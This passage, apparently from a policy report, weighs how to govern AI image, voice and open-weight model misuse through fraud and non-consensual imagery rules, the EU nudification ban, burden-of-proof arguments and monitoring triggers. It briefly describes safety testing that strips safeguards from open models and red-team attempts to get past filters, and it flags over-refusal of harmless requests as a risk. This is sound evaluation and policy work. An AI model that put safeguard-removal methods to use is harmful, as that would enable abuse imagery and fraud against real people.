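A hosted trial can mislead, however, because it measures misuse with the filters in place. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends that before release, developers retrain their own models to remove the safeguards and test what the altered versions can do. It also describes releasing models in stages. Selected security partners first tested the language model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, broader access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations.

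Waiting may also change the decision. If a competitor publishes an equivalent model during the year, the company's release will add less harm and less benefit than it would have at the start.

### The American review of open weights

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It asked how much these models increased risk compared with closed models and older technologies.

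In *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of the resulting report, NTIA found that open models added to the risk of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images because of the volume and speed of production they allowed. It was less worried about political deepfakes, since people could already make those with closed models. It also acknowledged that precise estimates were hard to produce. The evidence it cited for image abuse, mainly the rising number of AI-made images and the ease of making them, supports the finding that open models added risk, but doesn't show how much.

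The review also shows the danger of selecting models by size. It was meant to cover models with more than 10 billion parameters, but no open image generator was then that large. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make abuse material, had 860 million. NTIA therefore had to extrapolate from smaller models to discuss the harm for which it had the clearest evidence.

The full report advised the government to monitor open models and be ready to act, but not to restrict them for now. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Congress instead targeted the distribution of images with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. The act also gave platforms a year to set up a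 process for removing such images within 48 hours of a request.

### Why company safety frameworks concentrate on extreme risks

The large AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, rather than fraud and image abuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks are most useful when the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen instantly or be impossible to reverse.

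Fraud and image abuse have some of these features. The path to harm is credible because the harm already happens every day. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, on the scale of the "tens of billions of dollars" the forum cites as an example of large economic damage. But those losses are spread across about a million complaints, and AI caused an unknown share of them. A company can usually watch such harm accumulate and change its product before the total becomes catastrophic, whereas an engineered pandemic might leave no chance to correct a mistake.

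This is a good reason for separate procedures, but a poor reason to set no limits on common harms. The reasoning is also weaker for open weights, because a company that notices harm accumulating can no longer change the released model. The forum says many developers have broader policies for other risks. In practice these include terms of use, filters and account bans, which a company can usually change without the formal review that a framework requires.

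Adding fraud to the frameworks might not achieve much anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was highest at 34%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company may do more than it has committed to, but outsiders can't hold it to those extra measures.

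General laws do more to limit fraud than laws written specifically for AI. Fraud is a crime whatever software the offender uses, and some rules shift its cost to companies that can prevent it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Reimbursement doesn't depend on whether the caller's voice was cloned. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated ones.

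On intimate images, ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* contrasts American and British regulators, who focus on removing posted content, with the EU, which also regulates the systems that generate it. MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026) reports that the British regulator, Ofcom, confirmed in May that platforms should compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Fingerprinting can't catch newly made images. Since 2 August, deepfakes in the EU have had to carry labels (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), which are more useful against deception than against humiliation.

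### Voice and image tools that companies held back

Companies have sometimes restricted tools because of ordinary misuse, without a framework requiring it. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. The company published a research paper but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse.

OpenAI made a similar decision in March 2024 about Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI let a small group of partners use the tool on condition that they obtained the original speaker's consent and did not impersonate people. It cited the danger of synthetic voices in an election year and said it would use these tests to decide whether and how to release the tool more widely. A year later, it still hadn't released it more widely. This resembles the plan of waiting in the example, although other companies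 already sold voice cloning, so the delay may have prevented few frauds. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers, which would help protect them no matter which company's tool a fraudster used.

OpenAI began with something close to the most restricted option for its image generator, DALL-E 2. In 2022 it blocked users from uploading images of realistic faces, to limit deepfakes. It lifted the block that September, saying its safeguards had improved. Users had asked to edit family photographs, and a surgeon had used the tool to show patients how an operation might turn out. Stable Diffusion had come out a month earlier, so competition may have influenced the timing.

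None of these announcements estimated how many frauds or fake images the restriction would prevent. The companies judged that misuse was plausible and that delay was acceptable. That may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions prevented enough harm to justify delaying the benefits. Meta and OpenAI acted before a wide release, whereas X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, only after users had made many sexualised images.

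### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, requires no estimate of marginal harm. It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not put such a system on the market in either of two situations:

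- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes the material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

A person or business that uses a system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

The case for banning tools built for abuse doesn't depend on the size of the harm. If a tool has almost no legitimate use, a ban sacrifices almost no benefit, so any added harm is enough to justify it. A ban covers all nudification sites at once, so one site can't defend itself by arguing that its customers would go to another. Even if they would have used a photo editor instead, the people in the pictures would still have been wronged. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislators' reasons, describes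 non-consensual intimate material as a form of sexual violence. The law still allows adults to have such pictures made of themselves, provided that the system can reliably obtain and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

Banning a general-purpose editor would stop photo restoration, advertising and film work as well as fake nudes, so someone has to judge how much abuse is tolerable and how much inconvenience a filter may cause. The EU law applies that judgement to the safeguards rather than the harm. Its recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Applying that standard still requires measuring how often the system produces prohibited images, but testers can check this directly, without finding out what users would have done otherwise.

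The text also does not let a developer defend its tool by arguing that competitors' tools are just as bad. Companies' clauses about competitors can let the least careful developer lower the standard, whereas a state-of-the-art test can raise the standard for other companies when one improves its safeguards.

A fixed rule also leaves gaps, because it has to define what it covers. The recitals of the EU measure against nudification apps exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so the measure would not cover many of Grok's bikini edits. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the European Parliament's negotiations, nonetheless called it an "outright ban" on the apps in *AI Act*, the Parliament's press release about the vote. An estimate of harm could include such pictures if they distressed the women in them.

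The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models. In April 2026, while legislators were still negotiating the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their models. The recitals partly reflect this view, calling only for corrections that are reasonable given how a provider distributed its system. In October, Shultz and colleagues called for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. A developer can't correct a copy on somebody else's computer, but excusing the developer for that reason could reward the release method that makes correction impossible.

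The ban also needs enforcement. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten leading sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but even if it ended every EU visit to these sites, about five sixths of their traffic would remain unless the sites closed altogether.

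Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That may deter a large company more than an anonymous operator abroad, so regulators are also approaching the companies through which users find the tools. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the European Commission says it has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

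### Who should have to prove what?

When nobody knows the marginal harm, the release decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. In Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a submission to the NTIA review, 21 researchers put that burden mainly on those who wanted restrictions. They argued that critics must show how open models differ from search engines, closed models and other existing tools, and that the government should require "substantial empirical evidence" before imposing substantive requirements on developers. Restrictions, in their view, would sacrifice benefits such as competition, independent research and models in neglected languages. They made an exception for child abuse material and intimate images, where they thought the added risk already appeared significant, but their demand for more evidence still applied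 to fraud.

Shultz and colleagues want to move more of the burden to companies. They recommend requiring app stores, payment providers and website hosts to check whom they serve, and making them subject to "failure to prevent" liability on the British model. Under British bribery law, for example, a company is liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent them.

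When data are weak, the side with the burden of proof loses, as an invented example shows. A hotline receives 100 reports of fake nudes in the month before an image editor's release and 110 in the month after. Assuming that reports are independent and that nothing else changed, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 18 to a rise of 38. If critics have to show that reports rose, they fail, because the interval includes zero. If the company has to show that the rise was below 20%, it fails too, because the interval includes larger rises.

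Now suppose the same monthly averages hold for a full year before and after the release. The interval narrows to a rise of between about 2 and 18 reports a month, so one side can show that reports rose and the other that they rose by less than 20%. The decision then depends on whether such a rise is acceptable, and no longer on who has the burden of proof.

Real evidence often doesn't settle whether AI added victims. In the two Australian surveys, the proportion of young people who said somebody had shared sexual images of them fell between 2021 and 2026, while 1.7% of the later sample reported AI-involved sharing. Critics can't use the overall decline to prove that AI added victims, and developers can't prove that the AI-involved offences would have happened anyway.

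Each rule also creates a bad incentive. If critics must prove harm, a company benefits from not collecting data or not sharing it. If developers must prove that harm is low, critics can reject every study as too small, and only the richest companies can afford one large enough. The reasonable solution is to ask each side for the evidence it can provide. A company can report how often its filters fail and share data on misuse, while outside researchers are better placed to survey victims and study competing tools. Before an irreversible release, the developer should have the heavier burden of proof, because later evidence can't change the decision. If a company can withdraw a hosted tool within an hour, it makes more sense to allow the launch and let critics make their case from the company's data, as long as the company has to publish it.

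### Monitoring and triggers for reversal

A company that launches on incomplete evidence can decide in advance which results would make it change course. For the filtered editor in the example, the conditions might look like this, with thresholds that are again invented:

| What the company monitors | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' attempts to get past the filters | More than 1 in 1,000 succeeds | Block that kind of edit until a new test passes |
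| Requests to undress people in photographs | The daily number triples | Suspend editing of uploaded photographs within an hour |
| Confirmed complaints from people in edited photographs | More than 20 in three months | Stop editing of real people and investigate |
| A sample of harmless requests | The filters refuse more than 5% | Loosen or repair the filters |
| The model, its training data, its tools or its form of release | Any material change | Repeat the safety tests before launch |

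The last condition follows the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends running new tests after such changes instead of relying on earlier results. The condition on harmless requests is there because a restriction can also be too strict.

Complaints can help to rule out a large marginal harm, though they don't measure it, since some of the people who complain would have been targeted with another tool. The harm that users do with the editor is normally at least as large as the harm the editor adds. So if one victim in ten finds out and complains, the high-harm scenario of 1,000 added victims a year should produce at least 25 complaints in three months. A company that receives three can be fairly confident that the scenario is wrong. One that receives 40 can't conclude that the scenario is right, because most of those victims might have been targeted without the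 editor, but it has good reason to suspend the feature while it investigates. But if only one victim in a hundred complains, even the high-harm scenario might produce just two or three complaints, so the company would need a survey to learn how many victims never report.

Someone also needs the authority to act on a trigger when doing so costs money. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A stronger commitment would name the person who decides, set a deadline, and require the company to publish any decision to ignore a trigger.

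With open weights, most of these responses are unavailable. A developer can look for altered copies on public websites, or embed signals that help trace images to the model, but users can remove these signals. If the model proves more harmful than expected, the developer can only warn others and help platforms and police respond. The triggers therefore have to apply between release stages, after selected testers or users of a hosted version have had time to find problems and before the developer publishes the weights.
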